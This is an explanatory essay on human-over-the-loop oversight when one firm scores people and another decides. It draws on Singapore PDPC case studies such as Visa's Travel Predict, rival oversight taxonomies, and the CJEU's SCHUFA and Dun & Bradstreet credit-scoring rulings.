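# Human-over-the-loop oversight when a model provider scores and a deploying institution decides

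## How one organisation scores and another decides

In human-over-the-loop oversight, people supervise an automated decision system as a whole and can adjust its settings or take over from it, but they do not approve each decision. Organisations use it when there are too many cases for staff to read. Often one organisation builds a model and scores people, transactions or documents in bulk, and another turns the scores into decisions. The people who understand the model and the people who decide about a customer then work for different employers, and neither group sees the whole process.

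One small example is Travel Predict, a tool from the payments company Visa that uses a card's past transactions to estimate how likely the holder is to use it for travel. Visa sends these estimates as scores to the banks that issue its cards. A bank planning a travel promotion combines the scores with other information, such as how well its earlier promotions did, and decides which cardholders will get an offer. This description comes from the *Compendium of Use Cases*, a set of company case studies that Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) released in January 2020.

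### From a score to an offer

PDPC calls Visa the "model provider" and the bank the "model deployer". A provider, in this sense, develops a model and supplies its outputs, and a deployer uses those outputs to make decisions about people. The provider gives the deployer a score, a number that the model assigns to each case, usually an estimated probability or a rank. In Travel Predict, the score expresses a card's "propensity to travel".

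To act on a score, the bank needs a cut-off, meaning a score above or below which it treats a case differently, and it will usually have criteria of its own as well. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank has a million cards with scores between 0 and 1. It sets a cut-off of 0.7, which leaves 60,000 cards. It then removes customers who have refused marketing, are behind on their payments or had a similar offer last spring, which leaves 35,000. This last selection among scored cases is the final filtering. A card gets an offer if s ≥ t and f = 1, where s is the score supplied by Visa, t is the bank's cut-off and f records whether the card passes the bank's own filters.

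The bank can therefore change the outcome for thousands of people without changing the model. If it lowers t to 0.6, the offer reaches more people who will travel, but also more who will stay at home. Raising t wastes fewer offers but misses more travellers. A bank with money for 20,000 offers can instead rank the cards that pass its filters and take the top 20,000, so that its budget sets the cut-off. PDPC gives no cut-off and no list of filters, so it is unclear how the banks that use Travel Predict choose who gets an offer.

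Other parts of the card business divide the work the same way, some with more at stake. When a customer pays by card, Visa checks the transaction against more than 500 risk attributes in about a millisecond and shares a risk score with the customer's bank, which approves the payment, declines it or flags it for follow-up. A companion product, Visa Risk Manager, lets banks manage their own risk strategies and tolerance on top of Visa's analysis, and Visa advertises this control as a benefit in *Risk Essentials*. Mastercard has something similar to Travel Predict. It generates datasets about its cardholders and provides them to each card issuer, which sets the targeting conditions for its offers, according to Dynamic Yield's *User Travel Spend*, a help page for marketing software.

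### What Visa supervises and what it tells the banks

Visa oversees Travel Predict by tracking accuracy and quality in aggregate across many cards, and does not review each card's forecast by hand. PDPC places this tracking in the development phase, when Visa selects, trains and validates the model. That is a little odd for a case meant to illustrate supervision, which ordinarily happens while a system runs. PDPC says the human-over-the-loop approach leaves Visa room for some human intervention "when needed", but it does not describe what an intervention would involve or what would trigger one, and it reports no occasion on which Visa intervened.

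Visa had three considerations in choosing this approach:

- the materiality of the tool for the bank's cardholders, which is to say how much it matters to them
- its effect on the bank's marketing campaign
- operational feasibility, since millions of cards are in use worldwide and Visa cannot manually review the forecast for each

PDPC lists these without explaining how Visa weighed them against each other. Materiality is presumably low, since a wrong score means that a frequent traveller misses a discount or that someone with no travel plans gets an irrelevant email. The feasibility point is also hard to dispute, at least for Visa. Visa's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 4.9 billion payment credentials. Reviewing each one for a minute would take more than 40,000 people working full time for a year. Travel Predict only needs to cover the cards of banks that use it, but even a small fraction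 of that workload would be far too much for a marketing tool.

The banks get information about the model instead of reviewing cases. Visa gives them its general method, the top predictors behind the scores, and the model's main accuracy and precision figures. (Precision is the share of cards flagged for likely travel whose holders do travel.) It also supplies presentations and documentation so that a bank's technical staff can explain the tool to their own stakeholders. Visa uses an internal model risk management process to record the data inputs, the methodology, and questions of fairness and quality, in case its auditors ask.

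This information helps a bank decide whether to buy or keep the tool, but it is much less useful for decisions about a particular cardholder. If precision is 80%, for example, about one in five of the selected cards is a mistake, but the bank can't tell from that figure which ones are. PDPC mentions no disclosure from Visa to cardholders, and any explanation they receive would have to come from the bank.

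### In, over and out of the loop

"Human-over-the-loop" is one of three approaches to human oversight in PDPC's voluntary guidance for organisations deploying AI at scale. The approaches first appeared in PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) and took their present form in its second edition (2020). They differ in what a person can do about a decision, and PDPC asks organisations to choose among them mainly by the probability and severity of harm.

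Under **human-in-the-loop** oversight, no decision takes effect until a person actively approves it. PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition and then makes the final decision on both. The system has to give the person enough information to decide well, such as the factors it used and how it weighted them.

Under **human-out-of-the-loop** oversight, the system decides and nobody can override it as it runs. Examples are an online shop's recommendation engine and an airline scheduling system in which one model forecasts demand or disruptions and a second program turns the forecasts into a timetable, with no person in between.

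In 2019, PDPC defined **human-over-the-loop** oversight only as an approach that lets people adjust parameters while the algorithm runs. The 2020 edition keeps this and adds that a person monitors or supervises the model and can take control when it meets unexpected or undesirable events, such as model failure. Most readers would now take this addition to be the core of the idea. PDPC also treats "human-on-the-loop" as another name for the same approach. Both editions give the example of a satellite navigation system that offers several routes. The driver picks one and can alter the parameters on the way, because of congestion for instance, without reprogramming the route.

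The definition is sound, but the navigation example is a poor fit for a case like Travel Predict. A driver supervises one journey, sees the road and suffers if the route is bad. At Visa, the supervisors see averages over large numbers of cards. Someone at a bank then chooses from the results, and a third person, who may never have heard of Travel Predict, either receives the offer or does not.

PDPC also classifies DBS Bank's alert system as human-over-the-loop, although staff there review some individual cases and Visa's approach, as described, involves reviewing none. DBS, a Singaporean bank, developed its own model to sort alerts about possible money laundering, so it is both provider and deployer. Staff do not review an alert when the model is highly confident that it is a false alarm. They do when its confidence is low, and they examine alerts with a high risk rating in detail.

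The boundary between human-over-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop is just as loose. Grab, a ride-hailing company, makes over 5,000 trip allocations a minute and concluded, much as Visa did, that people could not check them one at a time. It also judged that a poor allocation does little or no harm to life. PDPC reports that Grab therefore chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach, while continuously reviewing the model's performance. The two companies had similar reasons and both supervise by statistics, yet their approaches have different labels. The difference should be Visa's power to step in, which is the least detailed part of the Travel Predict case.

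These definitions remain current in Singapore. In January 2026, the government launched a framework for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). The digital ministry's release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), presented it as building on the 2020 foundations.

### Questions the case leaves open

Travel Predict is a good illustration but very weak evidence, because it is a company's account of a low-stakes marketing tool, published by a body that was promoting its own guidance. The firms were also not a random sample. The regulator, PDPC, writes in the second volume of its *Compendium of Use Cases* that more organisations had come forward to share their practices. In the 2020 press release *Singapore and World Economic Forum driving AI Adoption and Innovation*, PDPC's parent authority, IMDA, claims that the featured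 organisations "effectively put in place" accountable practices, and names Visa among the contributors to a companion guide.

Nothing in the Visa case supports the word "effectively". It reports no error rate and no test of the oversight against either case review or no supervision. Another entry in the same volume, on a tool that predicts hospital bills, at least reports an average accuracy of 82%. Travel Predict shows how a company divided the work, but the case doesn't establish whether the supervision catches anything.

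It is also hard to say who decides. The bank chooses the recipients, but it does so using Visa's ranking, and it may never consider a card that wrongly received a low score. It is also unclear who chooses the level of oversight. PDPC addresses its guidance on human involvement to the organisations that adopt or deploy AI, yet the three considerations in the Travel Predict case are Visa's. Callsign, a London company that verifies users' identities for banks and others, handles this choice more openly. It works out the level of human involvement with each client, based on the client's appetite for risk, operating costs and customer experience.

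The Non-Profit Working Group on AI, made up of data scientists, academics and others in Singapore, anticipated this problem when it responded to the first edition. In its *Response to the PDPC's "A Proposed Model AI Governance Framework"* (2019), it warned that several companies might share the development, deployment and monitoring of a single system. For example, a company might buy a base model from one supplier, train it on data from another and then deploy the result. The group proposed that the deployer should be responsible for meeting the framework's requirements on operations and customer relations, if necessary by getting guarantees from its suppliers.

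A second difficulty is whether aggregate supervision can replace case review. Suppose a model scores a million cards with 91% accuracy, except for one group of 20,000 cardholders, for whom it is right only half the time. Overall accuracy falls to about 90.2%, which a supervisor could easily mistake for noise. A person reading cards one at a time might also miss the problem, because each error would look like an ordinary mistake and the pattern appears only when someone compares groups. The two kinds of oversight catch different failures, so the answer depends on which failures matter in a given use.

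Visa's argument that scale makes human review infeasible applies to Visa, which scores cards for many banks at once. Each bank sees only its own cards and, after filtering, a list of the people it is about to treat differently from the rest. The bank in the invented example has 35,000 names left and could review the few hundred closest to its cut-off in an afternoon or two. It needn't do this for a travel discount, but if the same list decided who got a loan, Visa's workload would not be a good reason for the bank to skip review.

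## What separates oversight over the loop from oversight in the loop

The bank in the invented example sets a cut-off, filters the cards and sends out 35,000 offers. Its staff have made choices, but it is hard to say whether they were in the loop or over it. Under PDPC's 2020 definition, a supervisor over the loop can observe the system, adjust its parameters and take over from it. An organisation can have one of these powers without the others, so it matters which ones the term requires.

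### Observing, adjusting and taking over

Oversight requires both observing a system's results and being able to act on them. Someone who never looks at the results has no basis for changing anything, and a manager who gets a monthly accuracy report but can't act on it isn't supervising in any useful sense. The EU's data protection supervisor similarly defines human oversight as monitoring a system's operation, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene (EDPS, 2025).

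Intervening can mean either of the other two powers, adjusting or taking over. Adjusting changes the rule for future cases, as when the bank raises its cut-off before the next campaign. Taking over changes what happens to current cases, as when staff halt a campaign or decide some of the cards themselves.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a test that amounts to asking what happens if the person does nothing. If no decision can be made, the person is in the loop and works like a gate. If the system decides anyway, but the person could have stopped or changed the decision, or changed the process behind it, the person is on the loop and works like a switch. They illustrate this with two adjacent levels on an older scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if a human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto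 the suggestion and then acts, so it can proceed even if the operator is absent.

Whether a person is in the loop or over it depends on their position in the decision process, not on how well they do the job. Someone who must sign before a decision takes effect is in the loop, even if they sign everything unread.

Baum and Laux also sort people on the loop by when they can act. A synchronous supervisor can change a decision before it takes effect. An asynchronous one reviews logs or audits afterwards and changes how the system treats later cases. An anticipatory one sets limits in advance and revises them as results come in. If a bank holds its offers for a week until somebody reviews the batch, that person is still synchronous, because the offers haven't taken effect. Only a synchronous supervisor can change the outcome for a particular customer.

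By this test, the power to adjust is enough to put someone on the loop, but PDPC can't easily agree. Its worked example of human-out-of-the-loop is an online food recommender whose operator regularly reviews whether that approach is still right. Grab has the same label and continuously reviews its model's performance. Both could presumably change their settings, as almost any company can with its own software, so if adjusting were enough, very little would be out of the loop. The boundary in PDPC's scheme therefore has to be the power to take over.

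Taking over from a model that scores cards in bulk could mean withdrawing the scores, going back to an earlier model, or passing a doubtful group of cases to staff. These options are more realistic than scoring a million cards by hand. An organisation that can't name such a fallback probably shouldn't describe itself as over the loop.

### Rival uses of the words

PDPC merges "over" and "on" the loop, but Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) separate them in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. In their usage, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, as with a queue of fraud alerts. A person over the loop sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance, for example by approving a deployment or auditing it from time to time. They think oversight over the loop scales well but detects harm to individuals late, and they recommend combining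 the approaches according to the stakes.

A third vocabulary comes from the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, written in 2019 by an expert group that the European Commission set up. The web guide *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the wording. Human-in-the-loop means that people can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considers in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. Human-in-command means that people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic and social effects, and decide when and how to use it.

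| What the person does | PDPC | Darapaneni and colleagues | EU expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each decision | In the loop | In the loop | In the loop, though being able to intervene is enough |
| Monitors and steps in on exceptions | Over or on the loop | On the loop | On the loop |
| Sets objectives and reviews aggregate results | Over or on the loop, if the person can also take over | Over the loop | In command |

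The rows are approximate. A veto window would satisfy the EU group's definition of human-in-the-loop but not PDPC's, which requires a person to act before anything happens. The EU group's definition of "on the loop" includes the design stage, so it fits Visa's and Callsign's supervision of model development better than PDPC's own definition does.

Commentators stretch the terms further. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, takes human-in-command to mean control of aggregate behaviour only. In its example, a system decides employees' salary increases, and the overseer checks that the overall results respect a set level of parity without examining individual rises. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) illustrates the same term with a researcher who reviews predicted safety risks in a clinical trial and approves, modifies or rejects the system's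 recommendations, which most people would call human-in-the-loop. Out-Law, a law firm's news service, summarises human-in-the-loop as intervention at every stage of the AI lifecycle, which differs from intervention in every decision cycle.

So a contract that promises "human-on-the-loop" oversight, with no definition attached, promises very little.

### Choosing a level by probability and severity

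PDPC offers organisations a matrix to help them choose a level of human oversight, based on the severity and probability of the harm a decision could cause to an individual or organisation. Each is rated high or low. In the food shop example, severity is low whatever the probability because the customer can ignore a bad recommendation, so PDPC suggests human-out-of-the-loop. PDPC doesn't work through an example with high severity or give thresholds for "high" on either axis.

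In its *Compendium*, PDPC squeezes the matrix into a single scale of harm, with human-out-of-the-loop at the low end, human-over-the-loop in the middle and human-in-the-loop at the high end. This loses something important. A natural way to put probability and severity on one line is to multiply them, which gives the expected harm:

E = p × h

where p is the probability of harm and h is its size. Suppose one system has a 50% chance of costing a customer $20 and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing a customer $100,000. E is $10 for both, but they need different oversight. With the first, the errors would show up in the statistics almost immediately. With the second, the statistics for several thousand cases might contain no error at all, and a person reading every case would approve about 10,000 correct decisions for each wrong one. Neither human-over-the-loop nor human-in-the-loop looks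 very reassuring there, and it might be better to cap the possible loss.

PDPC acknowledges some of the matrix's limits. It leaves the definition of harm to each sector, since the harm from a wrong diagnosis is very different from the harm from a wrong clothing recommendation. A footnote lists other factors that organisations may consider: whether the harm is physical, whether anyone can reverse it or obtain recourse, and whether human involvement is feasible or meaningful. A driverless car can kill someone, so the matrix suggests a human in the loop, but PDPC calls that impractical. For safety-critical systems, it recommends that a person be able to assume control, or that the system be able to shut down safely where human control is impossible.

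The matrix covers the harm from a decision about one individual or organisation, but bulk scoring can also cause harms that appear only across a group. PDPC itself gives the example of a stock recommendation algorithm that leads many investors to trade the same way and makes the market more volatile. An organisation could put each recommendation in a low-harm cell and miss the added volatility.

The harm also depends on how the deployer uses a score. A ranking of cards might belong in one cell of the matrix if a bank uses it to offer discounts and in another if the bank uses it to set credit limits. A provider can't fill in the matrix properly without knowing the intended use.

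### Four companies and their labels

HSBC is the easiest case to classify. A neural network scores each loan application and sorts applicants into risk tiers. Staff consider the score along with the applicant's debt relative to income, credit history and any severe warning signs, and then approve or decline the loan. Because staff make each decision, they are in the loop, which is also how PDPC describes them. Other people at HSBC oversee the model itself. An independent team validates it before deployment, and the bank then monitors whether it stays within set parameters. If a customer appeals, the bank looks into how the model produced the score and may update the model as a result. The people who do this work are over the loop with respect to the scoring model, even though PDPC applies one label to the whole arrangement.

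DBS's money-laundering filter is harder to classify. It screens alerts from an older system, without AI, that produces too many false alarms, and staff read only the alerts the filter can't confidently dismiss. Before relying on the filter, DBS ran it alongside the existing system for four months, on about 4,600 alerts. The bank now tracks the filter's metrics monthly, its machine learning team reviews the filter every six months, and a committee has to approve any retuning.

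All of this happens inside one institution, so the people who retune the filter can at least talk to the people who read the alerts. Baum and Laux put a person in the loop if no decision can be made without them, and on the loop if every decision is made without them by default. DBS's alert readers fit neither definition, because some alerts close without them and others wait for them. Splitting the process by type of alert solves this. The reader is in the loop for low-confidence alerts, but nobody is in the loop for confidently dismissed ones, which are supervised only by the people who oversee the filter as a whole.

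Suade Labs, which sells software that financial institutions use to produce regulatory reports and analyse the effect of regulations, deliberately uses both kinds of oversight. It chose human-in-the-loop for the results because interpreting them takes legal or policy knowledge, and a wrong recommendation could leave a client in breach of the rules. It chose human-over-the-loop for tuning. Suade normally tunes the model to prefer false positives (flagging something that doesn't matter) to false negatives (missing something that does), but it adjusts the balance for users who want the reverse, as its research found some do. The tuning also limits what the expert can catch later, since an expert who reads only flagged items won't see those the model failed to flag.

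Callsign and its clients divide the oversight between them. Callsign is over the loop when it develops its authentication model, while human intervention in use varies by client. In PDPC's illustrations, a bank may want less intervention for corporate customers because disrupting their transactions could have serious consequences, and a client may reduce it to save on handling customer feedback or to improve poor satisfaction scores. All of these reasons favour less human involvement, and none concerns the harm to a customer when the system lets a fraudster in. They differ greatly from the matrix's criteria. Callsign's own label also doesn't show how a particular client decides whether to block a payment.

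### Set-ups as computations

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) try to make these distinctions exact with computability theory, the mathematical study of what machines can compute. They model a set-up as an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, in this case a person, and continue with the answer. They call a question a "real query" if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The person may also have an emergency stop, which ends the run without an output, but the option of stopping doesn't make a query real.

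If x is the case, g is the machine's computation and a is the function that turns what the person sees into an answer, there are three main set-ups:

- **Trivial monitoring** has no real queries. The output is g(x) whoever is watching, and the person can only let it through or stop it.
- **Endpoint action** has exactly one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output: a(g(x)). Mathematicians call this a many-one reduction.
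- **Involved interaction** has more than one real query, possibly with no limit fixed in advance. The machine computes something, asks a question, uses the answer to work out what to ask next, and so on. This is a Turing reduction.

A route planner can work in any of these ways. It can offer one route for the driver to accept or reject, or several to choose from. It can also ask when the driver needs to arrive, then who else is coming, and finally suggest the train instead. A driver who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action, which is a stronger role than monitoring. The PDPC uses nearly the same example to illustrate human-over-the-loop.

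A long checklist doesn't by itself give staff a deeper role in a decision. Twenty yes-or-no questions, all fixed in advance, give the machine the same information as one choice from a menu of 2²⁰ (about a million) options. Chiodo and colleagues therefore place this set-up only slightly above an endpoint action, although they accept that people find twenty questions much easier than a million options.

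HSBC's loan decisions are endpoint actions if staff use judgement. If staff simply approved everyone in the better tiers and declined everyone else, a short program could replace them. Chiodo and colleagues think this is what went wrong with SCHUFA, a German company that supplied banks with scores for how likely a borrower was to repay. They argue that the banks appeared to perform endpoint actions but were only doing trivial monitoring, because they accepted everyone above a threshold and rejected everyone below it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing such a score can itself be an automated decision. PDPC doesn't report how often HSBC's staff depart from the score, so classifying their decisions as endpoint actions relies on the bank's own description.

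DBS's low-confidence alerts also lead to endpoint actions. The alerts it confidently dismisses involve no human query, so that part of the process is out of the loop. Suade's results probably belong with endpoint actions too, although its experts may go back and forth with the software more than PDPC describes. Callsign has no single place in the taxonomy, because each client builds its own set-up. Callsign's supervision of its model during development falls outside the taxonomy, since Chiodo and colleagues exclude human input at that stage.

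The taxonomy fits less well when the supervisor can adjust the system. Trivial monitoring matches on-the-loop supervision only where the supervisor can only stop the system. Someone who retunes a model or moves a cut-off can do much more, but they do it between runs, and the taxonomy describes a single run on a single input. One way to address this is to change the input. If x is one card, the bank's cut-off is part of the machine, but if x is the whole file of a million cards and the output is a list of recipients, choosing the cut-off is a real query, because 0.6 and 0.7 can give different lists.

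### The bank's staff, in the loop and over it

If the campaign counts as the decision, there is a good case that the bank's staff are in the loop. No offer goes out until they set the cut-off, choose the filters and release the list, so without them the scores would go unused. This arrangement passes Baum and Laux's test and fits the wording of PDPC's definition, which requires an affirmative action such as a command to proceed.

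A cardholder with a score of 0.69 might disagree, because nobody at the bank considered that card. The rule s ≥ t and f = 1 settles the outcome for every card in the file, whoever is on duty, and the person who releases the list approves 35,000 offers with one command. PDPC also expects a human in the loop to have enough information for an informed decision, and nobody could take in that much information about 35,000 people at once. For any one card, the staff are over the loop. They wrote the rule, can change it, and can add or remove a name before the emails go out. An analyst who removes a name becomes necessary only to that person's outcome.

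The first argument also weakens if the bank automates the campaign so that the software runs it every month with the previous month's settings unless someone changes them. Offers then go out even if nobody acts, so staff are over the loop even for the campaign. An analyst who looks at the March results and lowers the cut-off for April is an asynchronous supervisor. Visa may be supervising the same model across many banks. Baum and Laux describe this as nesting. The deployer sets up, runs and inspects its system while the provider's model is in service, so the deployer's oversight takes place within the period covered by the provider's.

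Both answers are correct, but they describe different decisions. The person affected usually wants to know whether anyone considered their case, and in that sense the bank is accurately described as "over the loop". A useful label has to name the organisation, the stage and the unit of decision. The bank's staff are in the loop for the release of each manually run campaign and over the loop for the selection of each card. At DBS, staff are in the loop for each low-confidence alert and over the loop for the filter as a whole. PDPC's single label for Travel Predict covers both Visa and the bank, so a cardholder can't tell from it whether anyone at either company looked at their card.

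## Who holds the decision when a score feeds a filter

Someone whose loan application is rejected usually wants to know who could have approved it. If one company supplied the score and another applied it, there may be no single answer, because different people control different steps of the decision.

### The steps of a decision

| Step | Who usually controls it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to predict | Provider | Travel spending, or failure to repay a loan |
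| Choosing the data | Provider, within the law | Past transactions, unpaid debts |
| Scoring | Provider | One number for each person |
| Setting the cut-off | Deployer, sometimes on the provider's advice | A score of 0.7, or the top 60,000 |
| Applying other criteria | Deployer | Income, consent to marketing |
| Making exceptions | Deployer | A loan officer approves an applicant with a low score |
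| Hearing appeals | Deployer for the outcome, provider for errors in the score | A customer disputes a debt on file |
| Stopping the system | Either | The provider withdraws the scores, or the deployer stops using them |

Real arrangements differ from this. A large client can commission its own model. Legislators can forbid the use of some kinds of data, in which case they decide part of the second step instead of either company.

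Travel Predict estimates how likely a cardholder is to travel, but a bank would probably rather know whose plans an offer would change, since a discount is wasted on someone who has already decided to book. The bank can't learn this by moving its cut-off on the travel score.

Only two steps, making exceptions and hearing appeals, require anyone to consider a particular person. They are the easiest to drop because the system keeps running without them.

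Written for each person i, the bank's rule for its travel offers becomes:

select person i if sᵢ ≥ t and fᵢ = 1

As before, sᵢ is the provider's score, t is the deployer's cut-off, and fᵢ is 1 if the person meets all of the deployer's own conditions.

The "and" in this rule limits what the deployer can do. Its conditions can remove people whom the score let through, but they can't bring back anyone the score kept out. For that, the deployer needs a second way in:

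select person i if (sᵢ ≥ t and fᵢ = 1) or xᵢ = 1

where xᵢ is 1 if a member of staff has admitted person i as an exception. If xᵢ is 0 for everybody, the deployer can veto the provider's favourable scores but has no answer to the unfavourable ones.

### A shortlist of 60,000

Suppose a provider scores 1,000,000 people. The deployer takes the top 60,000 and removes 10,000 of them using its own criteria, leaving 50,000. Of the 950,000 people who miss out, 940,000 do so because of their score alone, and the deployer's criteria account for the other 10,000, or about 1%.

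The deployer made the final selection, but it examined only 60,000 people, and even "examined" overstates its role if software applied the criteria. For everyone else, the deployer decided how many to exclude, and the provider's ranking determined which people those were.

How much this matters depends on the mistakes in the ranking and on whom they harm. Suppose that 50,000 of the million are suitable by the deployer's own standards, and that 40,000 of these are in the top 60,000. The shortlist then contains 20,000 unsuitable people. If the 10,000 whom the deployer removes are all unsuitable, the share of suitable people rises from 67% to 80%. But the 10,000 suitable people below the cut-off remain excluded, however carefully the deployer filters.

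With a travel offer, those 10,000 people miss a discount they never knew about. The bank loses some business, but its filter addresses the mistake the bank probably cares about more, sending offers to the wrong people. With a loan or a job, the harm is being left out, and the filter does nothing to prevent it. A person can try another lender or employer, but this won't help much if the new one buys the same scores. The American lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* concerns software that screens job applicants for many employers.

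The same numbers look better when the harm comes from being selected, as when a bank picks out customers for a fraud investigation. Everyone the investigation could hurt is then among the 60,000, so the deployer's staff have a chance to clear them before anything happens. Frauds below the cut-off still go unnoticed, but that is a different problem. It therefore helps to establish first whether the harm falls on people above or below the cut-off.

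The order of t and the deployer's conditions matters when staff use judgement, because they can judge only the cases that reach them. If both are fixed rules, the same 50,000 people remain whichever the software applies first.

### The SCHUFA case

The 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, addressed whether a company that only supplies scores can be the one making the decision. The dispute began after a woman whom the courts call OQ applied to TeamBank for a 5,000-euro EasyCredit loan in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which TeamBank described as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank rejected her application. She had no record of missed payments, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a trade news report on the case.

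OQ asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held about her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights because they were trade secrets. It added that it only sent information to its clients, and that the clients made the decisions.

OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who sided with SCHUFA in June 2020. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law allows three exceptions: when the decision is necessary for a contract,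 when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, and when the person has explicitly consented.

The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (7 December 2023) that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score and the company receiving it "draws strongly" on that score to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person scored. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

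That finding concerns people with low scores. Neither court found that a good score was enough to get a loan, so the facts fit the rule with t and f better than Chiodo and colleagues' description of a bank that accepts everyone above a threshold. A bank can apply many other conditions to high scorers and still leave the decision on low scorers to the bureau.

The finding is also weaker than it sounds. People with low scores may also tend to have low incomes or heavy debts, so a bank that never looked at the score might refuse most of them anyway. Stronger evidence would be that the bank refuses low scorers who look good on everything else. The Wiesbaden court had observed that a poor score almost always led to refusal even when the loan otherwise seemed worthwhile, according to PayTechLaw's legal commentary *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*. The CJEU didn't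 repeat that detail, although it is the best evidence that the score was decisive.

### The argument that scoring is deciding

The Court's reasoning has five steps:

1. Article 22 applies if there is a decision, if it rests solely on automated processing, and if it significantly affects someone.
2. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the word is broad enough to include the result of calculating a person's creditworthiness.
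3. SCHUFA calculates the score automatically.
4. When banks draw strongly on the score, a low one nearly always leads to refusal, so the score itself significantly affects the person.
5. Therefore SCHUFA makes an automated decision when it produces the score.

The Court supported this reading by warning that a narrower one would leave a gap in protection, because two companies could escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. Under the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask whoever made it for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but it generally couldn't, because it doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated it.

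The fourth step is the most contestable. SCHUFA doesn't set the bank's cut-off, and a score that one lender treats as decisive may be a minor consideration for another. *To Score Is to Decide*, a 2023 Verfassungsblog article by the legal scholar Nathan Genicot, raises this objection. The law requires the bureau to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would have to know in advance how a client will use the score. Employers and insurers may also use credit scores, each in their own way. An Austrian scoring company made a similar complaint in a case that Austria's Supreme Administrative Court decided in June 2026, asking whether it was enough that it might somehow, somewhere and at some time have favoured an automated decision (VwGH, 2026). The court applied the CJEU's test, under which the score must be decisive for a particular further decision.

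Genicot suggests a possible solution, which is to treat every credit score as a decision, whatever the client does with it. He points to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires credit bureaus to disclose scores to consumers and describe the key factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are later used. Treating every score as a decision would make the law much easier to apply. But it would also put a score that a bank barely considers in the same category as one that ends the application, which is a very broad meaning of "decision".

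The facts of OQ's case support a better reply, because SCHUFA knew a great deal about how its client would use the score. It had sent TeamBank a rating from a model named "Individual SCHUFA Scorecard TeamBank III", which was specific to the EasyCredit portfolio and incorporated the bank's own history of defaults. SCHUFA also adjusts its basic scores to the client's industry and the type of deal. A provider that tailors a score this closely can't plausibly claim not to know how the client will use it, and a provider that sells a standard score can ask in the contract how the client will use it.

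The gap in protection is a problem, but it doesn't show that producing a score amounts to making the decision. Lawmakers could close the gap by requiring the scorer to explain its scores while leaving the decision with the bank, which is roughly what the American law does. The CJEU didn't have that option because it was interpreting the GDPR, under which the right to an explanation depends on an automated decision.

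Its solution makes appeals awkward. Under two of the exceptions, Article 22 lets people demand human intervention from the organisation that made the decision. Someone at SCHUFA can correct a wrong entry or recalculate a score, but only someone at TeamBank could grant OQ a loan.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet gave her information, including a score, that showed her credit standing to be very good. The Vienna court hearing her case thought there were clear signs that this information didn't match the assessment that had led to the refusal.

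The CJEU held that CK, the person scored, had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, so that she could challenge the decision. The scorer can't meet this requirement with a complicated formula or a detailed description of every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. If a company claims trade secrets, a court or data protection authority can examine the material in private and weigh the company's interests against the person's, according to Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

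CK's case shows that people can learn little from their own scores. She apparently had a good score but still couldn't get a phone contract. To contest the refusal, she would have needed to know which assessment the operator received and how it used that assessment.

The Wiesbaden court decided OQ's case in late 2025. TeamBank had confirmed that it obtained SCHUFA's specialised score for every application, but argued that the score was one factor among many, alongside income checks and existing debts. The court still found that the bank relied on the score heavily enough for Article 22 to apply. The judges reasoned that a bank that needs a special model because standard scores don't predict well enough for its customers will give that model considerable weight. This is sensible, but the court inferred the score's weight from the bank's reasons for having the model. A count of low scorers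 whom TeamBank had accepted would have been more direct evidence.

SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose its formula, but it must explain why OQ's data produced 85.96%, rank the factors by influence, and show how changes in the data would alter the result. PPC Land reports that it must also explain why 85.96% meant "significantly increased to high risk". This is difficult because SCHUFA has to account for a judgement expressed by its client, TeamBank.

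### How German courts tried to prove reliance

The CJEU left national courts to decide whether a score played a "determining role" in a given case, and German judges disagreed about how to prove it. PayTechLaw describes a split between lower and higher courts. The Leipzig regional court required only an abstract risk that the score would be decisive. The Bayreuth regional court presumed the score was decisive, given SCHUFA's central position in the credit market, unless SCHUFA could show otherwise, and awarded the claimant 3,000 euros. The Bamberg regional court awarded 1,000 euros and prohibited SCHUFA from producing that claimant's score by purely automated means.

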